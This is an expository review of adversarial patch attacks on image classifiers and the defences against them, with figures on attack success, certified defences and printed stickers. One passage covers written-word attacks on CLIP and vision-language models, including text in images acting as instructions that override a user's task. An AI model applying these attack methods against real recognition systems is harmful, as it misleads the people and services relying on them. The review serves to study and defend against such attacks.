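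Park and colleagues then used the concept of a non-robust feature to study how much these perturbations have in common with real pictures of the class. A feature here is any number that a program can compute from a picture, and it is useful if it tends to be higher for the correct class. A useful feature is robust if it remains useful after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make, and non-robust otherwise.

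Suppose one feature averages +1 on birds and −1 on everything else, while another averages +0.1 and −0.1. If an attacker can shift either feature by up to 0.3, the first still separates birds from the rest, but the second can average −0.2 on birds and +0.2 on everything else, which indicates the wrong answer. Both features help on ordinary photographs, but only the first is robust. Training a network only for high accuracy favors using both.

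The experiment went as follows:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and pick one of the ten classes at random, such as "bird".
2. Add a perturbation that makes the original network answer "bird".
3. Label the altered picture "bird", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network from scratch on pictures altered and labelled in this way.
5. Test the new network on normal pictures with their correct labels.

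Step 1 picks the class at random, so the visible object gives the new network no information about the label. If the network can still recognize real birds, it must have learned something about them from the perturbations.

The new network classified 74.5% of the normal test pictures correctly when trained with ordinary perturbations, but only 23.2% when trained with universal ones. Guessing would get 10%, and the original network got 95.7%. So the network learned much less about birds from the universal perturbations, even though they look more like birds to people.

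Park and colleagues also varied how many pictures each perturbation had to work on. The new network's accuracy was between 57% and 61% with two to eight pictures, about 34% with 16, and about 20% with 32 or 256.

Most of the loss had occurred by 16 pictures, but the perturbations became clearly recognizable only at about 64. Class imagery therefore doesn't simply replace the non-robust features, since the two changes would then have happened together.

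Park and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations make less use of non-robust features than ordinary ones. Part of this difference may arise because the same universal perturbation appears on many training pictures, so a new network can learn that exact pattern and ignore everything else. A second result, which this repetition does not affect, supports their conclusion. The universal perturbations were also less likely to produce the target class on independently trained networks, which suggests that they depend less on features that different networks share.

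The accuracy figures don't apply to patches, because whether a feature is robust depends on the changes an attacker may make, and Park and colleagues allowed only faint ones. Their main limit corresponds to a typical change of about four brightness levels out of 255 on a standard ImageNet picture. A patch can contain fully visible fur and eyes, so it can imitate features that such faint changes could barely affect. Measuring how much a network can learn from patches would require repeating the experiment with patched pictures.

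The other findings suggest that an attack that has to work on many pictures tends to produce small recognizable patterns, even if nothing confines it to a small region. The resemblance in LaVAN's patches could then come from universality rather than the patch format. The weak transfer to other networks also matches results for the patches of Pintor and colleagues and of Croce and colleagues, which rarely produced their target class on networks the attackers had not used.

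### Networks trained to resist small perturbations

Adversarial training adds correctly labeled attacked pictures to a network's training data. If the attacks are faint perturbations, the network learns to rely less on features that such perturbations can reverse. Patches that depend on those features should then become much less effective.

Pintor and colleagues ran their ten patches on three ResNet-50 networks trained in this way. The table compares them with three ordinary networks that were also not among those used to make the patches:

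| Network | Accuracy lost | Target ranked first | Target among the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, first | 15.5 points | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Adversarially trained, second | 13.0 points | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Adversarially trained, third | 15.0 points | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 22.8 points | 9.0% | 48.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 28.4 points | 10.6% | 42.6% |
| MobileNet | 19.6 points | 1.7% | 14.1% |

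The patches fooled the adversarially trained networks fairly often but almost never made them predict the target class. Some of these errors must have occurred because the patch hid part of the picture. A class picked at random would be among the top ten 1% of the time. The rates in the last column are higher than that, so the patches still pushed these networks slightly toward the target class, though much less than they pushed GoogLeNet or Inception-v3.

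We would expect this if the patches rely partly on non-robust features. But Pintor and colleagues optimized them on three ordinary networks, and an adversarially trained network may differ too much from those for the patches to transfer. One of the networks trained on far more pictures, without adversarial training, ranked the target class first only 0.8% of the time. Optimizing a patch directly on an adversarially trained network would better test what such a network responds to.

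Metzen and colleagues optimized patches directly on defended networks, though they had trained these networks against patches rather than faint perturbations. The patches for the network trained with their own method were no longer recognizable and did not fool it. Recognizable patches made for other networks did not fool it either. Their training method starts from shrunken pictures of the target classes and turns them into patches, so the network presumably learned to ignore miniature class images. If so, whether a patch resembles its target class depends on the network under attack.

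### Patches made with an image generator

Patches optimized pixel by pixel are hard to interpret because they contain a lot of fine detail and few coherent objects. Two people might describe the same patch differently. Casper and colleagues therefore made patches with BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures of ImageNet classes. They started with a generated picture and adjusted the numbers inside the generator rather than the pixels. Because the generator has learned to produce objects and textures, the changes tend to look like objects and textures.

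The objective is otherwise close to that of Brown and colleagues, with an added penalty for fine-grained patterns. For disguised patches, Casper and colleagues added three more terms. The first rewards patches that a second network, trained to detect generated images, classifies as real. The other two use a separate classifier. One rewards patches that it assigns confidently to any class, and the other rewards patches that it does not assign to the target class.

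They compared this method with versions that left out one or more of its parts, making 250 disguised patches with each. The version without the generator or any of the disguise terms, which is essentially the method of Brown and colleagues, was the least effective at producing the target class. The comparison is somewhat unfair to that method because it counts only patches that the network did not recognize as the target when shown alone. This would have excluded pixel patches that clearly resembled their targets, as many of LaVAN's did.

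Some generated patches contain things that are associated with the target class but aren't examples of it. Patches for "barbershop" had the stripes of a barber's pole. Patches for "bikini" showed a particular type of skin, which Casper and colleagues consider a harmful association. Training a network only to predict labels does not require it to separate an object from whatever usually appears with it, and a patch can exploit either.

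### From coloured balls to a traffic light

A convincing description of a patch may still be wrong, because the patch might work through some hidden detail rather than the stripes or circles that people notice. Casper and colleagues tested their descriptions with copy/paste attacks. They looked for a recurring motif in the patches, found a photograph of a real object with the same motif, and pasted that object into other photographs. The new object would not contain the patch's hidden detail, so if it also fooled the classifier, the visible motif was probably what mattered.

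The main example used patches trained to make a network classify bees as flies, with only pictures of bees as backgrounds. The patches contained coloured balls, which suggested a traffic light. Pasting a traffic light into a photograph of a bee changed the network's output from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

This was a large change, even though the network's initial confidence was low. "Fly" had a probability of at most 45% before, and "bee" had at most 3% afterwards. By the softmax formula, the "fly" logit must have risen by at least 3.7 relative to the "bee" logit. In another example, the patches suggested that a blue object would make the network mistake an Indian elephant for an African one, and pasting one in had that effect.

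The patch contained what looked like a traffic light, which is not part of a fly, so it cannot have been just a picture of its target. Casper and colleagues generated other pictures that maximized the network's score for "fly" with no background photograph. These contained little that looked like a traffic light, and the pictures for "African elephant" had no more blue than those for "Indian elephant". The traffic-light-like balls apparently count as evidence for "fly" mainly when the picture contains a bee. When Casper and colleagues instead trained patches on photographs of traffic lights, still with "fly" as the target, the patches contained different features.

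However, these patches are universal only within one original class. A patch meant for any photograph has to contain evidence for its target class that doesn't depend on a bee being in the image. That may be why fully universal patches look more like their targets.

The published examples are also highly selected. For each attack, Casper and colleagues show the six photographs out of 50 on which the pasted object raised the target's probability most, and they report average probabilities for only those six. For most attacks they tried up to ten objects. If they tried each object on all 50 photographs, the six could be the best of up to 500 combinations. They don't report how often adding a traffic light makes the classifier label a bee as a fly across all 50 photographs, or how often an unrelated object does. Bees and flies are similar classes, as are the two elephants, so making a classifier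 confuse them is easier than making it label a banana as a toaster.

Casper and colleagues call this part of their evaluation a proof of concept, which seems right. The examples show that a person can sometimes interpret a patch well enough to predict a new mistake by the classifier, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how often this is possible.

### Written words as patches

An attacker can make a patch for some models by writing the target class's name on paper. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied this in CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. Used as a classifier, CLIP compares a picture with a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a meerkat", and picks the class whose caption matches best.

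In one example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a photograph of a meerkat has the word "iPod" written over it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes two simpler cases, an apple classified as an iPod because of a handwritten note and a dog classified as a pizza because of the word "pizza".

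Goh and colleagues traced the effect to individual units that respond to a concept in several forms. One unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, another responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and dollar signs were enough to make CLIP label a dog as a piggy bank. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, so being able to read helps a model match the two.

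A written label fits the definition of a targeted universal patch because it covers part of the picture, names the attacker's target class and can go on many photographs. It is a clear example of a patch that doesn't depict its target, since it contains no fur, eyes or miniature shapes. Making one requires no gradients, queries or knowledge of the weights. An optimized patch often fails on a new network because it exploits details of the network it was optimized on. A written word should transfer more easily, because networks that learned to read from similar captions learned roughly the same meaning for it. However, it only works on networks that can read, and ordinary ImageNet training does little to teach this.

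The weakness was still present in 2025 and 2026. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies written-label attacks on household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. *Dyslexify* (2025) lists several earlier defences, including retraining the model and adding a learned word to the captions. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) finds that the problem also affects larger models that answer questions about pictures, because many of them use CLIP to process images. *QuISE* (2026) points out that text in a picture can also act as an instruction to these models and replace the user's task.

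In the most recent work, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) located much of the effect inside CLIP. They examined its attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. Some heads responded mainly to objects, while others responded to pictures whose only similarity was their written text. Shifting the attention of these text heads away from the image raised accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% across five versions of CLIP and four sets of test pictures, and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by no more than 1%.

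Losing the ability to read does little harm to object recognition, where reading seldom helps. It would probably do much more harm to a system that has to tell apart two medicine boxes of the same shape by their labels.

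## Defences against patches and how well they hold

A patch changes an image's label only if it reaches the classifier intact, produces strong features and outweighs the rest of the image. Each defence interrupts one of these steps. Many defences stop existing patches but fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker recomputes the patch with full knowledge of the defence. Adaptive attacks also help explain how patches work, because they show which properties a patch does not need.

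### Cleaning the picture

Digital watermarking, which Jamie Hayes proposed in 2018, computes a saliency map and masks the region that seems to matter most to the classifier. Naseer, Khan and Porikli tested it with Inception-v3 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs in *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018). LaVAN patches, each fitted to one photograph and covering 2% of it, reduced accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, and watermarking raised it to 67.7%. But watermarking also reduced accuracy on photographs without a patch, from 75.6% to 52.8%. The defended network did better with a patch than without one, presumably because the patch drew the mask to the edge of the picture. Without a patch, the most salient region is usually the main object, so the mask hides what the network needs to classify.

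Naseer and colleagues proposed local gradient smoothing instead, because they had noticed that patches contain dense, sharp texture. Their program

1. measures how abruptly the picture changes at each pixel and scales the result to a value g between 0 and 1,
2. divides the picture into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels,
3. leaves a block alone if its average g is 0.1 or less, and
4. multiplies every pixel in the other blocks by 1 − λ·g, or by zero if that number is negative.

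With λ = 2.3, any pixel with a g above about 0.43 in those blocks turns black. Accuracy was 70.9% on the patched photographs and 71.1% on the clean ones, so the defence seemed to remove nearly all of the patches' effect.

It also seemed to survive an adaptive attack, which succeeded on 18% of 1,000 photographs, compared with 88% without a defence. But this attack ignored the smoothing step when it computed gradients, a shortcut meant for defences that have no usable gradient. Smoothing does have one. Yu and colleagues included it when they optimized universal patches against a ResNet-50, and accuracy fell to 1.0%. They tested several defences with patches recomputed for each:

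| Defence | Accuracy without patch | With a patch of the Brown type | With a LaVAN patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Digital watermarking | 42.4% | 32.3% | 32.7% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 69.8% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Feature norm clipping | 73.3% | 59.6% | 59.5% |

Ordinary patches depend on fine texture, since a slight blur roughly halved the success of Shao's. The collapse to 1.0% shows that patches can work without it. Optimization produces sharp texture by default, but produces other patterns when a defence removes that texture. The new patches may be smoother or may contain edges that still work after darkening.

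Watermarking resisted attack better, but it lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 34 points. A stronger attack on it is probably possible, because Yu and colleagues ignored the masking step when computing gradients and so did not train their patches to stay out of the saliency map. Subramanya and colleagues showed that patches can stay out of the map and still produce their target class.

### Capping the feature vectors

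Feature norm clipping, the last defence in the table, leaves the picture alone and changes the feature maps. Yu and colleagues designed it after estimating that a small universal patch must change the features near it by an unusually large amount. After each block of the network, a clipping layer computes the average length of the feature vectors. It then shortens any vector that is longer than α times this average, without changing its direction:

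gᵢ = (fᵢ/|fᵢ|)·min(|fᵢ|, α·mean|f|)

Suppose 40 of the 49 cells have vectors of length 1 and a patch gives the other nine a length of 5. The average is 1.73, so with α = 1.1 the cap is 1.91. Clipping reduces the nine cells' share of the total length from 53% to 30%. The patch raises the average and therefore the cap, which is one reason to clip repeatedly instead of only at the end.

Clipping adds about 5% to ResNet-50's computation and has no weights to train, although the defender must rerun the training data through the network to adjust some of its statistics. With α = 1.1, clipping raised ResNet-50's accuracy under the Brown attack from 0.3% to 59.6% and lowered its accuracy on clean pictures by 2.8 points. The gain on Inception-v3 was almost the same. MobileNet-V2 reached only 49.5% under the attack and lost 6.1 points on clean pictures.

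The gain supports the large-norm explanation because clipping still lets the patch's features favour any class and limits only how strongly they do so. If feature vectors of ordinary norm were enough to fool the classifier, an attacker who optimized the patch for the clipped network should have succeeded about as often as before.

The patches still made the network misclassify at least 19% of the pictures it had got right without them. In one failure, the correct class was "chocolate sauce", which has little texture. Yu and colleagues think the object's feature vectors were so short that even the patch's clipped vectors outweighed them.

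The 59.6% is accuracy against the patches that this attack found, and a better search could lower it. Clipping also shrinks the gradients that reach the patch, which may make strong patches harder to find.

### Training the network on patches

Adversarial training is difficult with universal patches because the best patch depends on the network's weights, which change at every training step. Computing a new universal patch each time would be far too slow. Metzen and colleagues instead keep a collection of 1,000 patches and update them as the network learns. Each patch has its own fixed target class, so that they don't all exploit the same weakness. For each training picture, the program

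1. draws five patches at random and keeps the one that causes the largest error,
2. improves a copy of it with five gradient steps,
3. trains the network to give the correct label for the picture with the improved copy on it, and
4. moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved copy.

Training on Tiny ImageNet took about two days on one graphics processor, compared with 11 hours for ordinary training. Most of the extra time comes from adversarial training in general, as the patch collection added only about an hour.

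Metzen and colleagues tested each network with several attacks, which used up to 2,500 gradient steps and many different settings. The patches covered about 14% of the picture:

| Training | Accuracy without patch | Patch optimized from noise | Patch optimized from a picture | Worst of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Standard adversarial training | 57% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
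| Universal adversarial training | 49% | 41% | 9% | 9% |
| Meta adversarial training | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% |

Universal adversarial training, an earlier method that updates a single patch, looked fairly effective against the first attack, but starting the optimization from a real picture was enough to break it. An untried attack might also do better against the new method, though this method withstood a much wider range of tests.

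Meta adversarial training also didn't reduce accuracy on clean pictures. The network was a ResNet, so averaging features that have no upper limit apparently doesn't make a network vulnerable by itself; its vulnerability also depends on its weights. But the result may not carry over from Tiny ImageNet to full ImageNet, or to patches larger than those used in training.

### Small receptive fields and a proof

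A certified defence can prove that no patch up to a stated size will change the label it gives a particular picture. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the label is correct and the proof succeeds. It is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack that meets the proof's assumptions, however skilled the attacker is.

PatchGuard, the defence of Xiang and colleagues, limits how many cells a patch can reach. It uses a network with small receptive fields, such as a BagNet. For a patch p pixels wide, receptive fields r pixels wide and cells s pixels apart, the affected cells fit into a window of width

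(p + r − 1)/s, rounded up

A 32-pixel patch covers 2% of the picture. In a BagNet with 17-pixel receptive fields and cells 8 pixels apart, it can affect a window of at most 6 by 6 cells.

PatchGuard then replaces ordinary averaging with robust masking. For each class, it sets negative local logits to zero, finds the window with the most evidence for that class, deletes it and adds up what remains. It predicts the class with the highest remaining total.

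The proof covers each window that a patch could affect. For a wrong class, let t be the evidence outside the affected window, which the attacker can't change, and e the evidence the attacker puts inside it. The defence deletes the window with the most evidence, which removes at least e, so at most t remains, however large e is. For the correct class, the attacker can at worst reduce the evidence inside the affected window to zero. The defence then deletes the strongest remaining window, so the correct class keeps everything outside those two windows.

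Suppose each of ten cells in a row gives the correct class 3 units of evidence and a wrong class 1 unit, and a patch can affect two neighbouring cells. The wrong class can have at most 8 units, while the correct class keeps at least 30 − 6 − 6 = 18, so no patch of this size can change the label. With ordinary averaging, the attacker could win by removing the evidence for the correct class from the two affected cells and giving the wrong class a total of more than 16 units there.

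On ImageNet, PatchGuard's certified accuracy against a 2% square patch was 26.0%. Its accuracy without a patch was only 54.6%, because small receptive fields prevent the network from using larger shapes. Yu and colleagues applied the masking step to an ordinary ResNet-50, for which PatchGuard's proof of robustness no longer holds. Accuracy was 67.0% without a patch and 33.8% against their adaptive patches.

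### Two rounds of masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) masks the picture itself, so it doesn't need small receptive fields and works with any classifier. It uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. For masks placed s pixels apart and patches p pixels wide, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. The standard set for a 32-pixel patch has 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide and covering about 8% of the picture.

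The defence works as follows:

1. Classify the picture 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority, keep it in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn. If the label never changes, return it.
3. If no label passes this test, return the majority label from the first round.

The proof requires the network to label the clean picture correctly under every combination of two masks. If it does, the defence can't return a wrong label for any patched version:

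- In step 1, one of the masks covers the patch and gives the correct label, so the masks can't all agree on a wrong one.
- In step 2, a wrong label fails because one of the second masks covers the patch and brings back the correct label.
- Step 3 can't return a wrong label either. If the majority is wrong, the mask that covers the patch disagrees with it. With the patch gone, every second mask gives the correct label, so step 2 has already returned it.

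Xiang and colleagues used a vision transformer to reach a certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. Accuracy on clean pictures was 83.9%, less than a percentage point below that of the undefended network. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for patches covering 8% of the picture and 20.5% for those covering 25%.

The defence labels 83.9% of pictures correctly but can certify only 62.1%. For each picture that it labels correctly but can't certify, at least one pair of masks changes the label. Two masks can hide about 16% of a picture. A successful patch may not exist for these pictures, because the certification test ignores the pattern inside the patch and depends only on whether the network recognizes partly hidden objects.

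PatchCleanser is slow, taking about 0.67 seconds per picture with 36 masks. A version with fewer, larger masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy was 44.3%. *PatchCURE* (2023) generalized the method by also masking feature maps partway through the network. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which adapts double masking to classifiers that give several labels per picture, still described PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single-label classifiers.

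### Certificates for pictures that may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean picture and its correct label. A deployed system has neither, and running the same test on the incoming picture doesn't help, because if a patch has fooled the network, the mask that covers it changes the predicted label and the picture fails the test.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem by using up to four masks. It certifies a picture that seems to contain a patch if there is some mask under which the label stays the same whatever three further masks MRCert adds. This guarantees that altering any one patch-sized region of the picture can't change MRCert's label. The clean original differs from the incoming picture in only one such region, so MRCert would give the original the same label. That label can still be wrong if the network misclassifies the original.

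The extra masks make certification harder. On ImageNet with 2% patches, MRCert certified 39.5% of clean pictures, while PatchCURE certified 53.4% with the same base network. Zhou and colleagues could prove for only 15.6% of clean pictures that every patched version would also receive a certificate. With 0.5% patches, this share was 38.7%.

In one test, 500 photographs were attacked with patches. Among the patched pictures that fooled the undefended network, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% when the patches covered 0.5% of the picture and 24.8% when they covered 2%. PatchCURE can't certify any such picture.

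### Warnings instead of corrections

A defence can certify many more pictures if it only has to warn of an attack. The usual method classifies the picture under each mask in turn and warns if any of the labels differs from the unmasked picture's label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced HiCert, which also warns if the classifier's confidence is low under any mask.

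The defence certifies a clean picture only if the network's confidence is below the threshold under every mask that causes a wrong label. An attacker can cause an error without a warning only by getting the same wrong label, with high confidence, under every mask. But one mask covers the patch, and under that mask the network gives either the correct label or a wrong one with low confidence, either of which triggers a warning.

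The table compares the certified defences on ImageNet with a 2% square patch:

| Defence | Accuracy without patch | Certified accuracy | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | correct label |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% | correct label |
| PatchCURE, as tested for MRCert | 81.4% | 53.4% | correct label |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | correct label |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.5% | 82.0% | correct label or a warning |

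HiCert's 82.0% is not comparable with the other figures. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, a detector that warned about every picture would have a perfect certificate but be useless. At the threshold that gave 82.0%, HiCert raised false alarms on 48.6% of the clean pictures that the network classified correctly. Using a threshold of 0.5 reduced false alarms to 25.6% and certified accuracy to 77.9%. On other datasets, with a threshold of 0.8, certified accuracy was 88.4% for CIFAR-100 with 2.4% patches and 91.7% for German traffic signs with 2% patches. An attacker may also be satisfied with triggering warnings if the system has no person to handle them.

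Detectors can instead learn to recognize patches from examples, but then they are not guaranteed to detect new ones. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) built detectors by combining features from existing networks with simple classifiers. They trained each detector on clean pictures and pictures with one of the ten ImageNet-Patch patches. On new pictures with the same patch, the best combination was right 99.0% of the time for ImageNet and 99.3% for COCO, another collection of photographs.

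On the other nine patches, the best average accuracies were 76.9% and 79.9%, where guessing would presumably get 50%. The classifiers that did best on familiar patches lost the most accuracy, so they had probably learned to recognize one pattern rather than patches in general. Adding noise to the pictures lowered the best detector's accuracy by another 5 to 6 points. The test was still fairly easy, because all ten patches came from the same method and Kumar and Agarwal did not optimize any of them to evade the detectors.

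Noise also made the patches more effective. With one common type of noise, the target success rate rose from 46% to 78% on ResNet-18 and from 4% to 31% on MobileNet. Noise alone would seldom produce the target class, so it probably helps the patch by weakening the evidence for the real object.

### What the guarantees assume

The standard certificates cover one square patch, at any position and with any content, up to a size that the defender chooses in advance. If the patch is larger, there may be no mask that covers it completely, and the proof then fails. Overestimating the size is safer. When Xiang and colleagues assumed a patch with four times the real one's area, certified accuracy fell but accuracy on clean pictures barely changed.

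Patches of other shapes need different masks. Xiang and colleagues showed that six mask shapes are enough to cover every rectangular patch of up to 1% of the picture's area, from a square to a thin strip. On 500 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy was 49.8% against all these rectangles and 68.2% against squares of the same area. The thin frame used by Żołna and colleagues is harder to cover, because a single rectangular mask over it would hide the whole picture.

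Defending against a second patch takes even more computation. The defence has to try pairs of masks in each round, and the proof has to check every combination of four. With 36 masks, that means about 67,000 combinations, compared with 666 for one patch. Certified accuracy on 500 photographs was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each and 63.2% against a single patch of 2%. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE couldn't certify any picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, which together cover about 9% of the picture.

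The proofs also assume that everything outside the patch stays the same. If a sticker casts a shadow or changes the camera's exposure, it alters pixels that the masks may not cover. The size limit is a share of the picture, so a sticker can exceed it just by being close to the camera.

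## Printed patches in front of a camera

Most of the success rates given so far come from images with the patch pasted in digitally. The printer, the lighting and the camera each change a printed patch's pattern before it reaches the classifier. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) attribute the relative shortage of research on physical attacks to such difficulties.

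### From file to photograph

Printing changes a patch's colours before the camera photographs it. A patch file can contain colours that a particular printer's inks cannot match, and the printing software replaces them with colours the printer can produce. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured the effect for one printer by printing a chart of 216 colours, scanning it and comparing each result with the colour they had requested. The median difference was 14.4 on the standard CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is just visible. The colours were also 46% less vivid on average. Some of this error may come from the scanner.

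Lighting changes the colours again. Dim light reduces the contrast between neighbouring parts of the pattern, a yellowish lamp weakens blue more than red, and glare on glossy paper turns some areas white.

A patch viewed from one side appears squeezed in one direction. A distant camera records it with fewer pixels, so fine detail disappears. Shrestha and colleagues designed a decal two metres wide, made of 256 by 256 points, for cameras looking down from the air. If each camera pixel covers 5.6 cm of the ground, the decal is only about 36 pixels wide, and each pixel averages a block of roughly 7 by 7 points. Poor focus has a similar effect, and Shao's digital test showed that even a slight blur can make a patch much less effective.

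The camera then processes the sensor's readings by reducing noise, sharpening edges and adjusting contrast. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) put the same classifier behind several image processors. They computed perturbations that fooled the classifier behind one processor but not behind the others, with a 92% success rate on the targeted processor. These perturbations were faint changes to the whole picture. A patch with strong colours probably depends less on how the camera processes the image, but one that works with one phone may still work less well with another.

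### What expectation over transformation can imitate

EOT is well suited to differences between photographs if a program can simulate them and compute a gradient through the simulation. Lighting, angle, distance, blur and sensor noise all qualify, at least approximately.

Athalye and colleagues used EOT this way for 3D-printed objects. During training they multiplied the brightness by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, and each colour channel by its own factor between 0.7 and 1.3. They also added random shifts and noise. They then took 100 photographs of a printed turtle whose pattern targeted "rifle". Inception-v3 classified 82 of them as "rifle" and only two as a kind of turtle. For a baseball whose pattern targeted "espresso", the figures were 59 for "espresso" and 10 for "baseball". The patterns covered the whole object, so these rates don't apply to small patches, but the results show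 that EOT can produce patterns that still work after being printed and photographed.

EOT is less suited to the printer's errors. If a printer makes much the same errors every time, training on random ones prepares the patch for many that never occur. Random changes to each channel also can't imitate two colours merging into one. Suppose a patch relies on the edge between two vivid greens, with green values of 0.9 and 1. Multiplying both by 0.7 leaves an edge between 0.63 and 0.7. If the printer can't produce either green, both may come out as the same duller green, which removes the edge. Athalye and colleagues used random colour errors anyway, because their 3D printer's colours varied from print to print. They expected that modelling the printer's real colour range would allow less visible patterns.

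For their eyeglass frames, Sharif and colleagues added a non-printability score to the loss. For a pixel of colour c and a list of printable colours c₁ to cₙ, the score is

NPS(c) = |c − c₁|·|c − c₂|·…·|c − cₙ|

The score is zero if c is on the list and grows as c moves away from all the listed colours. The attacker adds up the scores of all the pixels, which steers the optimization towards colours on or near the list. But Shrestha and colleagues point out that researchers usually take a generic list instead of measuring their own printer, in which case a low score doesn't guarantee an accurate print. They restricted their own patch to colours from the scanned chart.

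To test the effect of using only printable colours, they made two kinds of patch that differed only in the available colours, and repeated the optimization three times for each. The patches attacked networks that locate vehicles in aerial images, not image classifiers. These networks either label every pixel (segmentation) or draw boxes around objects (detection). The printable colours made the attack stronger on three of six standard segmentation networks. They made it weaker on two of four detectors and on CLIPSeg, a segmentation network that finds whatever a text prompt describes. There was no clear difference on the other networks.

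However, Shrestha and colleagues pasted the patches in digitally for this comparison, so it doesn't show how much the restriction helps when patches are printed. They also photographed printed decals on model vehicles. None of these attacks succeeded, and they calculated an upper limit of 13.3% on the success rate. If this is the usual 95% limit, they ran 21 trials. The simulated success rate was 12.1%, and at that rate 21 trials would all fail about 7% of the time, so the test is too small to show that printing stopped the attack from working.

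### The toaster sticker

Brown and colleagues printed their patch on a standard colour printer and did not optimize it for printable colours. In the two photographs of the banana on the table, adding the sticker changed VGG16's label from "banana" (97% confidence) to "toaster" (99%). This was a white-box test because VGG16 was one of the five networks they had fitted the patch to. They advise readers who print the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright, which suggests that they trained it on a limited range of rotations.

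The demonstration shows that a printed patch can fool a classifier. The two photographs are of the same table with and without the sticker, so the sticker almost certainly caused the change in the classifier's output. The demonstration also shows that an attacker can sometimes succeed without correcting for the printer's colour errors.

Brown and colleagues tried the sticker in a variety of real scenes but did not report how many attempts succeeded, so a published success doesn't show how often the sticker works. If the true success rate were only 10%, someone who took 20 independent photographs would still have an 88% chance of getting at least one success to publish.

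Brown and colleagues also tried the sticker on Demitasse, a third-party phone app that recognizes objects. It had some effect, but only when it took up a significant fraction of the image, more than in the banana photograph. They suggest that the patch may have done worse than in their digital black-box test because they had not optimized it for printing. The app's network could also explain the difference, since it was not one of the networks in the digital test and may have used other classes. Running photographs of the printed sticker through the held-out network from the digital test would have distinguished between the two explanations.

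### Ten printed patches beside nine objects

Casper and colleagues ran a larger test with the disguised patches they had made with an image generator and trained with random changes in colour, blur, noise, rotation and perspective. They chose the ten patches out of 100 with the highest average target confidence in digital tests, printed them, and photographed each one next to nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a pair of jeans. ResNet-50 classified all nine objects correctly without a patch. Over the 90 photographs with a patch, the average confidence in the target class was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318.

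The results must have been very uneven. Confidence can't fall below zero, so with a standard deviation this large, some photographs must have scored above 0.6, while many others probably scored close to zero. The average also doesn't give the success rate, because with 1,000 classes a target can rank first with a confidence of 0.3 or second with 0.45.

Casper and colleagues note that the results from the 90 photographs are not independent, since each patch appears in nine of them. This makes the average less precise. Its standard error would be about 0.03 if all 90 results were independent, but about 0.10 if each patch always gave the same result, because there would in effect be only ten results.

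Choosing the ten best patches raises the average. If the digital confidences of the 100 patches were spread evenly from 0 to 0.6, and printing halved each of them, all 100 printed patches would average 0.15, but the ten best would average 0.285. The figure of 0.312 is therefore a poor estimate for a typical patch, but a fairer one of what an attacker could achieve, because anyone can test 100 patches on a computer and print only the best. Casper and colleagues chose the ten before printing, so they did not pick patches that happened to photograph well.

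The selection also affects the comparison with the digital results. Casper and colleagues report that the patches lost less than half their effectiveness in the physical world. Some of the ten may have been chosen partly because they scored well by chance in the digital test, and these would have scored lower on new pictures even without printing. The loss due to printing and photography may therefore be slightly smaller than it appears.

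### Tests that count photographs

*Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out* (2020) reports a test of a printed universal patch against the image recognition of two Chinese shopping platforms, Taobao and JD. The researchers photographed four products at five angles of up to 30 degrees and at four distances from 0.3 to 1 metre, 80 photographs in all. Without the patch, Taobao identified 100% of them correctly and JD 95%. With the patch on the products, accuracy fell to 56.25% on Taobao and 55% on JD. This was a black-box attack, since the researchers had optimized the patch on their own ResNet-152.

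The attack was untargeted, and the researchers describe no control for the photographs, though they used a plain white patch as one in their digital tests. The sticker may therefore have caused some of the errors simply by hiding part of the packaging.

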